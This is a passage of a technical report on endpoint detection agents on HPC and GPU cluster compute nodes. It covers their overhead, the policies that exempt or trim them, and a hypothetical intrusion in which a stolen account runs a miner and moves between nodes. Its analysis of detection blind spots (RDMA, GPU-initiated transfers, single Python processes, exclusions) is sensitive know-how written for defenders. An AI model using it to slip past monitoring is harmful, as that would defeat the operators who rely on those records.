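Most clusters already run monitoring software on their compute nodes to track performance, power and temperature. Its overhead gives an idea of how much slowdown operators will accept. One such monitor, in production on three clusters at one computing centre, reads between 750 and 3,176 values per node every second, including processor counters, memory statistics and network counters. In tests from 2019, it slowed Linpack on a single node by 0.7% on the cluster with the fewest readings and by 4.1% on the cluster with the most readings, which also had the slowest cores.

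Its developers also ran four parallel applications on up to 1,024 nodes. Three never slowed by more than 3%. The fourth, AMG, sends many small messages and synchronises very often. Its overhead rose steadily with the number of nodes and reached 9% at 1,024. Most of AMG's slowdown remained when the developers replaced the real readings with dummy values that took almost no time to produce. The main cause was therefore sending the data, which competed with the job's own messages for the network. AMG ran best when the monitor sent its data in bursts twice a minute, while the other three ran best with a steady stream. A separate management network would avoid the conflict.

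*Host-Side Telemetry for Performance Diagnosis in Cloud and HPC GPU Infrastructure* reports that its monitor used 1.21% of the host's processor time on a node with four Nvidia A100 GPUs that were exchanging data. The monitor uses eBPF to follow network interrupts, disk operations and switches between processes 100 times a second, and reads the GPUs' sensors ten times a second. The 1.21% figure doesn't measure the slowdown of the GPU job, which could be anywhere from zero to several percent, depending on which core the monitor used and when.

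Both monitors collect far less than an EDR agent. An investigator could not use them to find out which program a user started, which files it opened or where it sent them. They also take most of their readings on a timer, so their workload stays much the same whatever the job does, whereas an EDR agent does more work when the job makes more system calls. The results show that compute nodes can run a permanent background program with an overhead of a few percent or less if the job doesn't synchronise too often, but they are weak evidence about the overhead of EDR.

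### The results side by side

The measures in this table differ, so a 1% in one row is not necessarily as good as a 1% in another.

| Monitoring | Machine | Job | Measure and baseline | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| auditd | 1 core | Nginx | Time per request, against no collector | 597–821% |
| auditd | 32 cores | Nginx | Same | 11–35% |
| auditd | 32 cores | Postmark, many small files | Time per transaction, against no collector | 78–116% |
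| Sysdig | 32 cores | Postmark | Same | 8–22% |
| auditd, Sysdig or LTTng | 32 cores | OpenSSL and 7-Zip | Computing speed, against no collector | 0.1–3.7% |
| NoDrop | 1 to 32 cores | Mixed applications | Time per request, against plain Linux | 6.58% on average |
| eBPF on security hooks | 24 cores | Connections; program starts; file creation | Processor time, against no tracing | 0.9%; 1.1%; 7.3% |
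| Arhuaco | 16 cores | Physics jobs | Running time, against containers alone | Up to 2.5% |
| Cluster performance monitor | Up to 1,024 nodes | Three parallel applications; AMG | Running time, against no monitor | Up to 3%; up to 9% |
| GPU host telemetry | 1 node, 4 GPUs | Data exchange between GPUs | Monitor's share of host processor time | 1.21% |

### Training, loading data and compiling

None of these tests used an AI training job, a data loader or a software build, but the event rates allow a rough estimate of the overhead for each.

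An agent has little to record once a steady training loop is running with its data already in memory. The most similar workloads in the tests are OpenSSL, 7-Zip and Linpack, and their results suggest an overhead of around 1% or less on a host with spare cores. Some of that overhead may not slow training, because the GPU can keep working through its queue while the host is delayed.

A data loader that reads millions of small files is different because it makes many system calls. If a node reads 10 million images an hour, or about 2,800 a second, and each image takes five system calls to open, examine, read and close, the loader makes 14,000 calls a second. At about 400 nanoseconds per call, roughly what Falco's sample statistics show for a pair of hooks, monitoring uses 0.6% of one core, spread across the loader's processes.

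So the hooks alone would hardly matter. But the collector now receives at least 14,000 records a second, possibly on a single thread, and the Postmark results show that overhead in file-heavy work can reach 20% even with a fairly efficient collector. The loader has to keep the GPUs busy, so whether anyone notices the overhead depends on how much time the loader has to spare.

A virus scanner that delays each file opening would be much worse. If it takes one millisecond per file, the loader's processes together spend 2.8 seconds waiting for every second that passes. The node would need about three more loader processes to make up for the waiting, and even more if the scanner can't check several files at once. Packing the same images into 1,000 large files largely removes the problem, because the node then opens only one file every few seconds.

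A software build starts a compiler thousands of times, and each compiler opens many small files. Agents watch these two kinds of work most closely, and they may also scan the compiler's output. A build could easily slow down more than anything else on a cluster, but this matters less because a slow build usually delays one user for a few minutes and leaves no GPUs idle. Operators who test an agent with a build because it is easy to measure will find an alarmingly high overhead that has little to do with training.

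### What is still missing

The research literature appears to contain no independent test from 2025 or 2026 of a commercial agent on GPU jobs or on multi-node jobs. Vendors and operators may have run such tests without publishing the results.

The open-source collectors are an imperfect substitute for commercial agents. They could overstate the overhead, because a commercial agent usually records far fewer events. Dong and colleagues obtained five days of data from a security company's EDR product on more than 300 servers and office computers. The data held 17 million events, or about 40 a second across all the machines, while the script that overwhelmed Sysdig could produce 1.6 million a second on each core. The collectors could also understate the overhead, because a commercial agent may scan files, apply rules and block programs, and none of them did any of that in the overhead tests.

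Tests on one machine also leave out most of what makes a cluster different. They report an average or a median, which hides the long, scattered interruptions that slow a synchronous job most. In the overhead tests of auditd, Sysdig and LTTng, the records never left the machine, so the network conflict that slowed AMG could not occur. The published set-ups also lack a parallel file system, where opening a file can require a request to a distant server.

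Monitoring also uses memory on the central servers. One EDR vendor's manager told Dong and colleagues about a trial of graph-based detection for a customer with 1,200 machines. The analysis needed 800 MB for each machine, and the server ran out of memory after 40 machines.

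## Policies and manuals: how agents come to be left out, trimmed or switched off

Operators have lacked good measurements from large clusters when deciding whether to put agents on compute nodes. Some have written down what they decided and why. A troubleshooting step or kernel update can also weaken coverage without anyone treating it as a security decision.

### What individual sites require

Texas A&M University has one of the clearest written rules. Its compute nodes need no security agents if users can enter the cluster only through access nodes, the access nodes have the full set of agents, and there is no direct route to the compute nodes. Otherwise, every node needs the agents. A new firewall rule that opens a direct route could therefore end the exemption for every compute node.

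Texas A&M University is stricter about staff computers. It allows administrator rights only on devices where the EDR agent is installed and sending data. Checking for data matters because a degraded agent can be installed yet record nothing. The university's *Security Agents Decision Chart* also requires an agent that guards against data leaks on some devices, depending on the data they hold, who uses them and whether they are being taken abroad.

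Purdue University's first standard for its clusters, *High Performance Computing (HPC) Security (S-33)* (2026), doesn't mention endpoint agents. It makes the computing centre responsible for collecting and reviewing logs from login nodes, schedulers and management interfaces, but doesn't list compute nodes. The centre must also isolate the management, compute and storage networks, look for unusual activity and preserve evidence for investigations. A cluster could meet these requirements with or without agents on its compute nodes.

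Campus-wide rules often sound stricter. NC State University requires all endpoints to run software that scans for viruses and malware, which appears to include compute nodes. The University of Texas at Austin asks for controls proportionate to the data a system handles, and in some cases requires staff to file a security exception report. It classifies a system by the most sensitive data involved, so a machine that stores only public data still counts as confidential if people use it to reach a confidential application. By the same logic, a diskless compute node would take its classification from the shared storage it can read.

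By contrast, the Japanese cloud provider GMO Internet made EDR standard on its managed GPU clusters from 1 July 2026, and security staff at another company in its group watch the alerts around the clock, according to its *"GMO GPU Cloud" Addresses Cyberattack Risks to AI Development Infrastructure* (2026). Customers pay nothing extra, according to a Japanese news report, クラウド Watch's *GMOインターネット、「GMO GPUクラウド」のマネージドHPCクラスタにEDRセキュリティ監視を標準搭載* (2026). GMO evidently thinks it can sell GPU clusters with EDR on them, which is mild evidence that the overhead is tolerable. The evidence would be stronger if GMO published the overhead and confirmed that the agent runs in full on every compute node.

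EDR also doesn't make up for poor maintenance. An earlier SemiAnalysis review, *ClusterMAX 2.0*, found outdated versions of Nvidia's container toolkit, with vulnerabilities rated critical, on both the login and compute nodes of a brand-new GMO cluster. GMO's scanners had already flagged the packages, and an update was due. An EDR agent might record an attack that exploited such a vulnerability, but it wouldn't patch the toolkit.

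### What NIST's overlay allows

Operators who want official backing for an exemption can find some in NIST's security overlay for supercomputers, which adapts a general list of security controls to these systems. The draft released for public comment, *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay* (Guo, Licata and colleagues, 2025), took the 287 controls in NIST's baseline for moderate-impact systems, added one more, and gave special guidance or comments for 60 of them. The final version, published on 4 May 2026 (NIST, *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay*, 2026), uses the same baseline and again tailors 60 controls (Guo, Licata and colleagues, 2026), though the wording of individual controls may differ from the draft's.

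The draft's guidance on malicious code, control SI-3, gives some support to both sides. Operators may tailor the control for different zones if it harms performance or puts the system's mission at risk. But Guo and colleagues also call real-time process scanning "the most effective approach". The problems they describe come from scanning files. A periodic scan of a large file system is often infeasible, and several compute nodes may scan the same shared data. An operator who keeps virus scanners away from the parallel file system can cite those comments. One who removes EDR from compute nodes can cite only the general clause about performance, and should be able to show that EDR harms it.

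The draft also assumes that the computers people connect from have malware protection, so that a scanner checks data before it reaches the cluster. However, in their comments on another control, Guo and colleagues note that clusters are typically far more permissive about external systems than the rest of an organisation. A university can require antivirus software on its own laptops, but it has much less control over a collaborator's laptop in another country.

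The draft follows logging guidance from CISA, the US federal cybersecurity agency. Operators are to add logging detail first in the management zone, then in the access, data storage and computing zones, according to the risks they need to manage. They may drop events if the risk is tolerable, and should look for duplicates, because a parallel job can make many nodes log the same event.

Logs are still needed where the priority is low. Guo and colleagues warn that cutting records of privileged actions, such as commands run with administrator rights, may be riskier than summarising or discarding other events. They also want operators to respond quickly when logging fails on a cluster with diskless nodes, because those nodes can't store records permanently while the central log server is down.

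Their advice on vulnerability scans could easily mislead an operator who applied it to EDR. They say that scanning one compute node may be enough if many are identical, and that for diskless nodes it is enough to scan one copy of the image. This works for vulnerabilities because every node that boots from the image has the same flaws. But an intruder may be on only one node out of a thousand, and scanning the image would not reveal that.

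The draft also offers little help to an operator who wants to test an agent properly. Guo and colleagues recommend that tests in the computing zone emphasise performance, but concede that a test system as large as the real one is often impractical. Operating-system noise is hardest to see on a small test cluster. The overlay also lets each organisation tailor it further, so two clusters could both follow it while one ran EDR on every node and the other ran it on none.

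### Federal orders on EDR and logging

US federal agencies face a second set of rules, with less room for exemptions. In memorandum M-22-01 of October 2021, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) directed agencies to deploy EDR and give CISA access to it. OMB counted servers as endpoints, along with workstations and mobile phones. Two months earlier, in memorandum M-21-31, it had set out four levels of event logging, numbered 0 to 3, and given agencies two years to reach level 3. Agencies must keep most of the logs readily searchable for 12 months and in cheaper storage for another 18.

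An agency could not use the overlay as a waiver from these orders, because the draft explicitly leaves OMB's authority unchanged. The two sets of rules are partly compatible, since Guo and colleagues cite M-21-31 and an agency can use their ranking of the zones to decide where to begin. The rules conflict if the agency never gets to the compute nodes.

In December 2023 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported that 20 of 23 agencies had not reached the logging level that OMB required. That figure covers all kinds of systems, so it is weak evidence about supercomputers in particular. Neither memorandum binds universities or private AI companies.

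### From a slow job to a disabled agent

When a user complains that jobs have become slow, an administrator may suspect the agent. Microsoft's guide to this problem on Linux starts with turning off real-time protection, which monitors files and processes, to see whether performance improves. This is a reasonable test, but if the job speeds up and the administrator moves on to the next complaint without turning protection back on, it stays off.

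Administrators must turn real-time protection back on for the guide's second step, which counts the files that the agent scans for each process. Microsoft then recommends an antivirus exclusion for the process with the highest count. If performance was still poor with real-time protection off, EDR may be the cause, and Microsoft recommends a global exclusion, which applies to both antivirus and EDR. The guide repeatedly tells administrators to consider carefully whether an exclusion is safe, but it has no step for removing one later.

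The method picks out the busiest programs, which may also be the ones an investigator most needs to see. One of Microsoft's sample reports covers 47,382 events in 18 seconds. A database client produced the most, and bash, the standard Linux command shell, came third with 3,557. On a compute node, the busiest program could well be Python. A global exclusion for Python might make training faster, but it would hide an intruder's Python script. Excluding one dataset directory would hide much less.

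One of the diagnostic commands records system activity for only 20 seconds. If an administrator runs it while a training job is starting, it will mostly capture programs and libraries loading, and the resulting exclusion may stay in place for years after that loading ends.

Exclusions for shared file systems are easier to justify. If 1,000 nodes each scan the same 10-terabyte dataset, they read 10 petabytes in total, when one scan would give the same result. But the files may go unscanned if the team that runs the compute nodes excludes shared storage because it expects the storage team to scan it, while the storage team leaves scanning to the compute nodes.

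### Kernels, images and licences

An agent can lose some of its functions when it runs on an unsupported kernel, as CrowdStrike's does in reduced functionality mode. Clusters are especially prone to this because the kernel on a compute node must also work with the GPU driver, the fast network and the parallel file system. Guo and colleagues point out in the draft overlay that vendors' schedules may limit when operators can apply patches, and that some jobs run for longer than an organisation normally allows for applying a patch. An operator may therefore have to keep an old kernel after the agent's vendor has stopped supporting it, or adopt a new one before the vendor supports it.

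A node can also lack an agent because nobody put one in its image. NC State provides code for Puppet, a tool that configures many machines automatically, and one of its profiles sets up the required malware protection. Machines that take their configuration from the campus system therefore get the scanner by default. A cluster usually has its own images and administrators, so it may never receive the campus settings. An inventory that lists only machines with the agent won't show which nodes lack it.

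Licence cost is a weak reason to leave GPU servers unprotected, though it may put off a university with a small security budget. At an assumed $100 per node per year, licences for 1,000 nodes would cost $100,000 a year. A single server with eight high-end GPUs can cost several times that. Cost is a stronger reason for older clusters with many cheap nodes and for sites whose vendor charges by processor core.

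### The outage of July 2024

Fear of crashes is easier to defend. On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent its Windows agents a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million devices, by Microsoft's estimate. Even customers who tested new versions of the agent before installing them received the update, because it contained only detection data. CrowdStrike withdrew it after 78 minutes, but many computers had to be repaired by hand.

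The fault didn't affect Linux, which runs on nearly all supercomputers, but Linux agents have also caused kernel crashes. Updating all machines at once is also risky on a cluster, because a synchronous job normally stops when a single node crashes.

Suppose a job uses 1,000 nodes with eight GPUs each and saves a checkpoint every hour. A crash at a random moment wastes half an hour on average, which is 4,000 GPU-hours, plus the time it takes to restart. An agent that slowed the same job by 0.1% would waste 5,760 GPU-hours over 30 days. One crash a month therefore wastes nearly as much GPU time as a constant slowdown too small for most tests to detect. For an operator who cares mainly about throughput, the agent's reliability and update schedule matter at least as much as its processor use.

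This is a stronger reason to control updates than to go without an agent. After the outage, CrowdStrike announced that it would release detection data in stages and give customers more control over when they receive it. A cluster operator could then test each update on a few nodes first, or delay it until a long job has finished.

### Telling an exemption from neglect

A cluster without agents is more dangerous if its administrators believe the agents are running than if they have formally exempted it, though the two cases may look identical to an intruder. With a formal exemption, somebody has named the exempt nodes, given a reason, approved the risk and arranged for other records. Administrators who believe the agents are running have no reason to look for other evidence.

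| How coverage weakens | Resulting state | What a deliberate decision would leave behind | What suggests neglect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the entrance has agents | No agent on compute nodes | Written approval and regular checks for direct routes | Nobody has checked the routes since the cluster opened |
| Troubleshooting | Detection only, or exclusions | A measurement before and after, and an end date | Real-time protection is off and nobody knows why |
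| Shared storage is excluded | Agent with exclusions | A named team that scans the files elsewhere | Each team expects the other to scan |
| The kernel is unsupported | Degraded agent | An alert and a date for the repair | The inventory counts heartbeats as protection |
| The image has no agent | No agent | An exception that names the image | The nodes are missing from the inventory |

A written exemption can also turn into neglect if it isn't updated when the cluster changes. A cluster may meet all of Texas A&M's conditions when it opens, but no longer meet them after a research group asks for and gets a web service on one of the compute nodes.

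### The case for guarding the entrance

A cluster might have ten login nodes and 1,000 compute nodes. Operators can run the agent on the login nodes with all its features, including the ability to kill processes, because ordinary security products work there and a short stall doesn't delay synchronous jobs.

An intruder with a stolen password also first appears in the access zone, along with the address the connection came from. The scheduler then records which account received which node and when, and the draft overlay restricts users to the compute nodes the scheduler has assigned to them. An investigator can combine these records to follow an account from its login to its job to the node. If compute nodes have no connection to outside networks, stolen data also has to leave through the access zone, where the agents are.

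Records from compute nodes would be harder to interpret because researchers run newly written programs that no security vendor has seen. Guo and colleagues accept that a list of approved programs may be impractical on such a system, because staff would have to update it constantly. An agent that treats unfamiliar programs as suspicious would raise many false alarms. Under heavy load, it might also miss real attacks, as the open-source collectors did. Complete records from ten login nodes could well be more useful than incomplete records from 1,000 compute nodes.

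The agent is also a risk. It runs with high privileges and, in many products, accepts commands from a central console. Anyone who takes over that console may be able to run programs on every machine with an agent. Leaving the agent off the compute nodes protects them from such an attack.

Access controls at the point of entry can also limit the damage a new or stolen account can do. MIT gives new users limited access to its supercomputing hardware and observes them before allowing them more, according to HPCwire's *Top HPC Players Creating New Security Architecture Amid Neglect* (2023).

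These arguments are strong for a cluster with a closed network, attentive staff and no especially valuable data. But they hold only if the login nodes are the only entrance, and if login-node and scheduler records are enough to work out who is running what.

### How many entrances there are

Most clusters can be entered by more than one route. The access zone's data-transfer servers and web portals need the full set of agents as much as the login nodes do. Administrators often connect by a separate route, and Guo and colleagues recommend that their path into the management zone not overlap with the users' path. This is good practice, but an agent on the login nodes won't record an intruder who takes the administrators' path with stolen credentials. The machine through which administrators connect therefore needs an agent too.

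An inference host that accepts requests directly from outside breaks Texas A&M's condition by design. It is less clear whether a compute node that can make outgoing connections meets the condition. Many jobs need to download software or data, but a program that connects out to an attacker's server can receive commands over the same connection. An operator who checks only for routes into the cluster could overlook this risk.

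Some attacks also begin with a legitimate login. NIST listed firmware exploits and side-channel attacks among the threats to compute nodes in an early draft of its guidance on cluster security (HPCwire, 2023). A side-channel attack infers secret data from indirect signs, such as how long an operation takes. A firmware exploit can alter the software that starts the machine, giving an attacker access that survives a restart. A user with a valid account could try either from inside an ordinary job. Intruders have also broken into real clusters, as a later section describes.

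### What a login node can show

Users typically submit jobs by typing a short command on the login node. An EDR agent there can record the command, the account and the script's name, but the script itself runs on the compute nodes. If a Python process in the job starts curl to download a program, the login node has no record of it. The scheduler's log includes the job's run time and the number of nodes it used, but not the download.

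*Towards Efficient HPC Systems for Agents* (Zheng, Marthen and colleagues, 2026), a study at Harvard, tests how much an operator can learn from the login node about who or what submitted a job. It measured how much of the work on a university cluster came from coding agents, which are AI programs, such as Claude Code and Codex, that edit files, run commands and submit jobs for a user. The cluster has more than 1,740 compute nodes and 2,000 GPUs. From 7 July to 1 August 2026, 1,611 users submitted about 7.1 million jobs, or roughly three per second.

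Users with coding agents made up 19.5% of the observed population but accounted for 55.8% of submitted jobs and 42.7% of GPU-hours. The coding agents issued a median of 3.53 commands a minute, compared with 0.17 for people.

A coding agent uses its owner's account, so the account name on a job doesn't show whether a person or a program submitted it. Zheng and colleagues had to infer this from the processes on the login nodes. They attributed a process to a coding agent if it descended from a known coding-agent program, and to a person if it descended from an interactive terminal with no such program in between. They excluded all other processes. That is reasonable for a study of workloads, but a security team would want to examine the excluded processes most closely, because they could include commands sent over a remote connection without a terminal.

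The researchers took a full snapshot of each login node every five minutes and checked selected processes every 200 milliseconds. They acknowledge that they missed some short-lived processes. One that lasts 50 milliseconds has about a one-in-four chance of being caught. eBPF would have collected the data more efficiently, but using it would have meant adding kernel-level monitoring to a cluster in daily use.

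The study gives some support to protecting the login nodes. Even with simple tools, the researchers could reconstruct the sequence of actions in a session, and an EDR agent that records every program start should do better. But their data on the compute nodes came from the scheduler and GPU utilisation, which indicate how much work a job did, not what the work was. At three jobs a second, nobody could read the scripts to find out. Login-node records can show whose account submitted a job, and often which program submitted it, but not what the job did once it ran.

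Texas Tech University's *Security and Privacy* allows AI agents only on compute nodes. This rule protects the shared login nodes from heavy use, but if everyone obeyed it, the Harvard method would find no coding agents on those nodes. If a site with such a rule also exempted its compute nodes from endpoint agents, its coding agents would run only where no EDR recorded their commands.

### What AI laboratories disclose

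AI laboratories have a particular reason to monitor their compute nodes, because a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, have to be in the memory of the GPUs that run it, and anyone who copies the weights has the model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report from the US research institute RAND, identifies 38 ways an attacker might steal weights and defines five levels of security, from protection against amateurs to protection against the most capable states. It recommends keeping all copies of the weights on a small number of systems with access controls and monitoring.

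That advice is hard to reconcile with an exemption for compute nodes. The laboratory can store fewer copies, but a training run or a popular service still needs the weights on many GPU servers at once. RAND's recommendation doesn't specify whether the monitoring has to run on those servers or can be done on the network and in storage.

The laboratories' own statements are general. When Anthropic introduced stronger protections in May 2025, it described more than 100 security controls, including limits on how fast data can leave its systems, a requirement that two people approve access to weights, and controls on which programs may run on its machines. In a June 2024 account of its research infrastructure, OpenAI described blocking outgoing network traffic by default and using gVisor, which puts an extra layer between a container and the kernel, for riskier tasks.

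Some of these measures could reduce the need for a conventional agent on each GPU server. A limit on outgoing data, for example, slows any attempt to copy a model's weights, even if the host records nothing. But outsiders can't tell from these accounts which sensors run on a given GPU host, or how often engineers switch them off. Laboratories may have good reason to keep such details from attackers, though the secrecy also makes their claims about monitoring hard to check.

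### How common the practice is

Policies and manuals show that operators sometimes exempt compute nodes and how agents can end up weakened, but not how often either happens. There seems to be no public survey of how many clusters run a full agent on their compute nodes. The closest evidence is the federal audit, which measured logging across whole agencies, and a questionnaire in which Dong and colleagues asked how much overhead people would accept. The sites with published rules may also be unusual, because an operator who has lost coverage by accident has no document to publish.

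A survey question about whether compute nodes "have EDR" would probably overstate coverage, because the count would include nodes whose agents are in reduced functionality mode or ignore Python and the shared storage. A better question would be how many nodes sent at least one process event in the past day, which most EDR products could report from data they already hold.

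## Technical analysis: what an agent on a GPU host does not see

A GPU host can have two kinds of blind spot. The first exists because the agent is missing, degraded or trimmed, and a full agent would remove it. The second remains even with a full agent, because the activity takes place on the network card, on the GPU, inside a running program or below the operating system, where the agent has no hooks. The second kind doesn't justify accepting the first. An agent that can't follow most RDMA traffic can still record which programs ran on a node.

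### A stolen account in a valid job

Suppose someone steals a doctoral student's password, logs in at two in the morning and submits a 12-hour job for one node with eight GPUs. The job script downloads a cryptocurrency miner and starts it on the GPUs, and the miner connects to an outside server. Later the intruder logs in from that node to a second one, where the student already has a job running, and copies files from a folder shared by the student's research group.

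The login node and the scheduler record the login and the job under the student's account. The only unusual detail in these records is the time of night, and many researchers work at night. Any further evidence depends on the agent on the compute nodes.

| Event | Full agent | Agent with exclusions | Detection only | Degraded agent | No agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miner starts | Recorded, with the process that started it | Recorded unless excluded | Recorded | Recorded by some products | No record |
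| Miner contacts a server | Recorded | Recorded unless excluded | Recorded | Usually no record | No record |
| Login to the second node | Recorded on both nodes | Recorded unless excluded | Recorded on both nodes | Partial at best | System login log only |
| Copying the group's files | Recorded if file events are on | No record if the folder is excluded | Recorded if file events are on | Usually no record | No record |
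| Response | Agent can kill the miner or isolate the node | Agent can isolate the node but may ignore an excluded program | Staff must use other means | Isolation may fail | Staff must use other means |
| After a reboot | Uploaded events remain | Uploaded events remain, with gaps | Uploaded events remain | Few events, if any | Only what other systems logged |

These entries are inferred from how agents work and from vendors' manuals. No published test seems to run the same intrusion through all five states. The entries for a degraded agent are vague because some products, such as CrowdStrike's, stop recording altogether, while others, such as Microsoft's, lose only some kinds of event.

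An agent can also record activity without raising an alarm. Miners are common malware, so a commercial agent would probably recognise a well-known one. If the intruder ran an unfamiliar program instead, the events would stay in the central system until somebody had a reason to look at them.

### What investigators lose

The process history is probably the biggest loss. Without it, nobody can trace the chain from the job script to the download tool to the miner, and eight GPUs busy mining look the same as a successful training run. If the site keeps copies of job scripts, the script may show the download, or it may only name a file that the intruder has since deleted.

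Movement between nodes is harder to reconstruct without an agent, though access controls can limit that movement. *HPC with Enhanced User Separation* (Prout, Reuther and colleagues, 2024) describes the controls at MIT Lincoln Laboratory's supercomputing centre. Users can open a remote session only on nodes where they have a job running. For each new connection, a firewall also queries both machines to find which user owns the process at each end, and normally allows the connection only if the users match.

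Both controls would let the intruder in the example through, because the student has a job on the second node and the student's account owns both processes. They separate users well, but they can't distinguish an account's owner from a thief using the same account. An agent records what the account did after the connection opened, and that record might distinguish them.

Staff without an agent can still stop the miner by cancelling the job, taking the node out of the scheduler, shutting its network port or switching it off. Cancelling the job discards the contents of the miner's memory, and switching off a diskless node discards everything on it. An agent that isolates the node cuts its network connections but leaves the miner in memory for investigators to examine. If the node belongs to a larger synchronous job, any of these steps will stop the rest of that job too.

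Guo and colleagues recommend cleaning nodes between jobs, which can include resetting the GPUs, but this also destroys evidence. They consider it unreasonable to install forensic tools on every compute node. A site that follows this advice and runs no agent may have no trace of the miner left a few minutes after the job ends. It could hold a suspicious node back from cleaning, but only if it noticed the problem before the cleaning began.

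### RDMA traffic

An ordinary network transfer goes through system calls that an agent can hook. RDMA splits the work into a control path and a data path. On the control path, the program sets up a pair of queues for sending and receiving, and registers the memory that the network card may use. On the data path, it writes a request into a queue and then writes to a doorbell register on the card. The card fetches the data and sends it without a system call.

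*JANUS* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that iptables, a standard Linux packet filter, can't capture packets on the data path because those packets bypass the kernel. An agent that relies on the kernel's network hooks has the same problem. Some earlier systems check only whether a program may set up its queues. *JANUS* considers this insufficient because nothing inspects the traffic after set-up succeeds.

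The host at the other end may do even less. *Bedrock*, by Xing, Hsu and colleagues, explains that the transfer doesn't involve the server's processor. The server's agent runs on that processor, so the transfer never triggers its hooks. Agents on both machines could therefore record the set-up and miss every transfer that followed.

Even the set-up of an RDMA connection can be hard to detect. The Lincoln Laboratory firewall controls most RDMA connections indirectly, through the ordinary TCP connection that programs usually use to arrange them. Prout and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't cover programs that use InfiniBand's own connection manager instead, a limitation that operators found in a working system.

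The official guidance by Guo and colleagues also warns that direct memory access between nodes may bypass the kernel and thereby lose its protections, such as SELinux, which enforces access rules on Linux. They add that the speed, novelty and complexity of accelerators and fast networks can make suspicious activity hard to detect. *RoCE BALBOA* (2025) goes further, stating that bypassing the operating system means bypassing all its security features.

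Slides from the Linux networking conference Netdev describe a risk in inference. One server processes a user's prompt and sends the KV cache, the model's stored intermediate results, to a second server that generates the answer. The cache travels over RDMA, which bypasses the kernel's encryption, so anyone who can tap the network can read it. The slides report no attack, but the example is realistic because the cache derives from the user's prompt.

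#### Transfers that the GPU starts

Until recently, a thread on the host queued network transfers on the GPU's behalf. Some newer libraries let the GPU write the request and notify the network card directly. This saves time but removes the last function call on the host that a sensor could hook for each transfer. *SigmaTrace* (Baydamirli and Unat, 2026) notes that these operations look like the GPU's other memory accesses. The network card still counts the total traffic, but the vendors' profilers can't attribute it to a particular process or GPU.

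Baydamirli and Unat's tool records such transfers by putting ordinary host memory where the GPU expects the doorbell. A thread on the host detects each write, records the request and passes it on to the GPU. Using the tool on an inference job, they found that traffic between nodes was uneven by a factor of 2.13, which existing profilers had not revealed. The part of the tool that traces transfers started by the host slowed a standard data exchange on 128 GPUs by 1.3%.

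This is the closest thing to a published test of the RDMA blind spot. It concerns performance profilers, so applying its conclusion to EDR agents is an inference. The inference is safe because an agent that hooks only the kernel has even less access to these transfers than a profiler. The tool is not a ready-made replacement for an agent, because it loads into the program it measures, which suits an engineer studying their own job better than a security team studying someone else's.

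#### How much RDMA hides

The fast network usually connects only machines inside the cluster. To send the group's files outside the cluster, the intruder in the example would have to use the ordinary network, where the agent's hooks and the site's firewall both work. Opening a file on the parallel file system also takes a system call, even if RDMA carries the contents, so a full agent that records file opens would still have each file's name.

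RDMA mainly hides data moving from one node's memory to another's. This matters most on clusters that several customers share or whose memory holds something valuable, such as model weights.

### Code and data on the GPU

A program that uses a GPU first opens the driver's device file and reserves memory, and an agent can record both steps. The program then submits work to the GPU, either through further system calls or by writing to memory it shares with the driver, which produces no system call to hook. *gpu_ext* (Zheng, Yu et al., 2025) concludes that eBPF on the host "treats the GPU as a black box". From the host, eBPF can trace commands to the driver but not what happens on the chip.

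One proposal would add hooks to Nvidia's driver and run small verified programs on the GPU itself to improve memory management and scheduling. A security tool could in principle use the same hooks. However, according to the proposal, GPUs have no good way to contain a fault, so a badly written loop can halt the whole device. Operators who already worry that an agent will crash the host will be reluctant to run another one on the GPU.

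This blind spot does little harm in the stolen-account example. The agent can't tell from the GPU's work whether the program is mining or training, but it doesn't need to, because it has the program's name, its parent process and the address it contacted. In general, an agent can still detect that a program started, and the program's results still have to leave the GPU through the host or the network.

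However, some attacks need no new program on the host. *ShadowScope* (Almusaddar, Williams and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker who operates entirely within the GPU, for example by exploiting a memory error in another user's GPU code. It cites earlier work in which such an attack made a model's predictions much less accurate. The victim's program on the host runs as before, so an agent finds nothing unusual in its system calls.

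Almusaddar and colleagues look for these attacks in the GPU's performance counters, which count events such as instructions and memory accesses. They record a trusted run of each GPU program and compare later runs with it. In controlled tests on two Nvidia GPUs, a Tesla V100 and a GeForce RTX 4060, the method detected up to 100% of attacks, with a false alarm rate as low as 0%.

The method would be hard to use on a research cluster, where users run new code every day and no trusted recording exists. The counters are also too slow to capture very short programs, and operators often block access to them because one user could use them to spy on another. *Xtrace* (2026) reports that programmers now combine many operations into one large GPU program for speed, which makes that program's behaviour harder to read from counters.

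#### Leftover data and encrypted data

A GPU doesn't clear its memory when the scheduler assigns it to another user. Prout and colleagues explain that the GPU cannot detect the change of user, so the previous user's data stays in memory and registers. The next user's program could read some of it without opening a file or making a connection. Lincoln Laboratory runs the vendor's clearing procedure after each job. This is a better safeguard than any sensor because it removes the data instead of trying to detect someone reading it.

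Confidential computing creates a blind spot on purpose. It keeps a job's data inside a trusted part of the processor and GPU, protected from the rest of the machine, including the operator's software. An agent outside this area presumably can't inspect what happens inside, so the customer would need to run one there. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) had to piece together how Nvidia's version works because it is proprietary and very complex. A security team that wants to know exactly which events remain visible will have the same difficulty.

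GPU use does leave some traces on the host. *A Survey of Techniques for Improving Security of GPUs* (2018) reports that examiners can sometimes tell from system memory alone which processes were using a GPU. On a diskless node, that evidence lasts only until the next reboot.

### One long Python process

Agents monitor program starts closely, but a Python process can download and unpack a file, read a dataset, contact a server and run new code without starting another program. The agent still records the file activity and connections if those events are switched on, but not which lines of Python caused them.

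A normal training script may fetch its dataset from the internet, write checkpoints and report its progress to an outside website. An interactive notebook is even harder to follow, because each new piece of code runs in the same process. A researcher may open one in the morning and type code into it all day. An agent that relies on program starts would record one event for the whole day's work, plus any commands the researcher ran outside Python.

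If the intruder in the stolen-account example used a Python program for everything, the agent would have no record of curl starting or of the miner. It would still record the connection to the outside server, but would attribute it to Python, like hundreds of legitimate connections. A global exclusion for Python would remove that record too.

This limit is an inference from how the hooks work. A simple test would run the same ordinary and suspicious tasks once as separate programs and once inside a single Python process, then count how many the agent records and how many it flags in each case. Nobody seems to have published such a test for a GPU cluster, so the size of the loss is unknown. It is probably large for detection rules that look for suspicious programs and smaller for rules that look for suspicious addresses.

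### Containers and shared accounts

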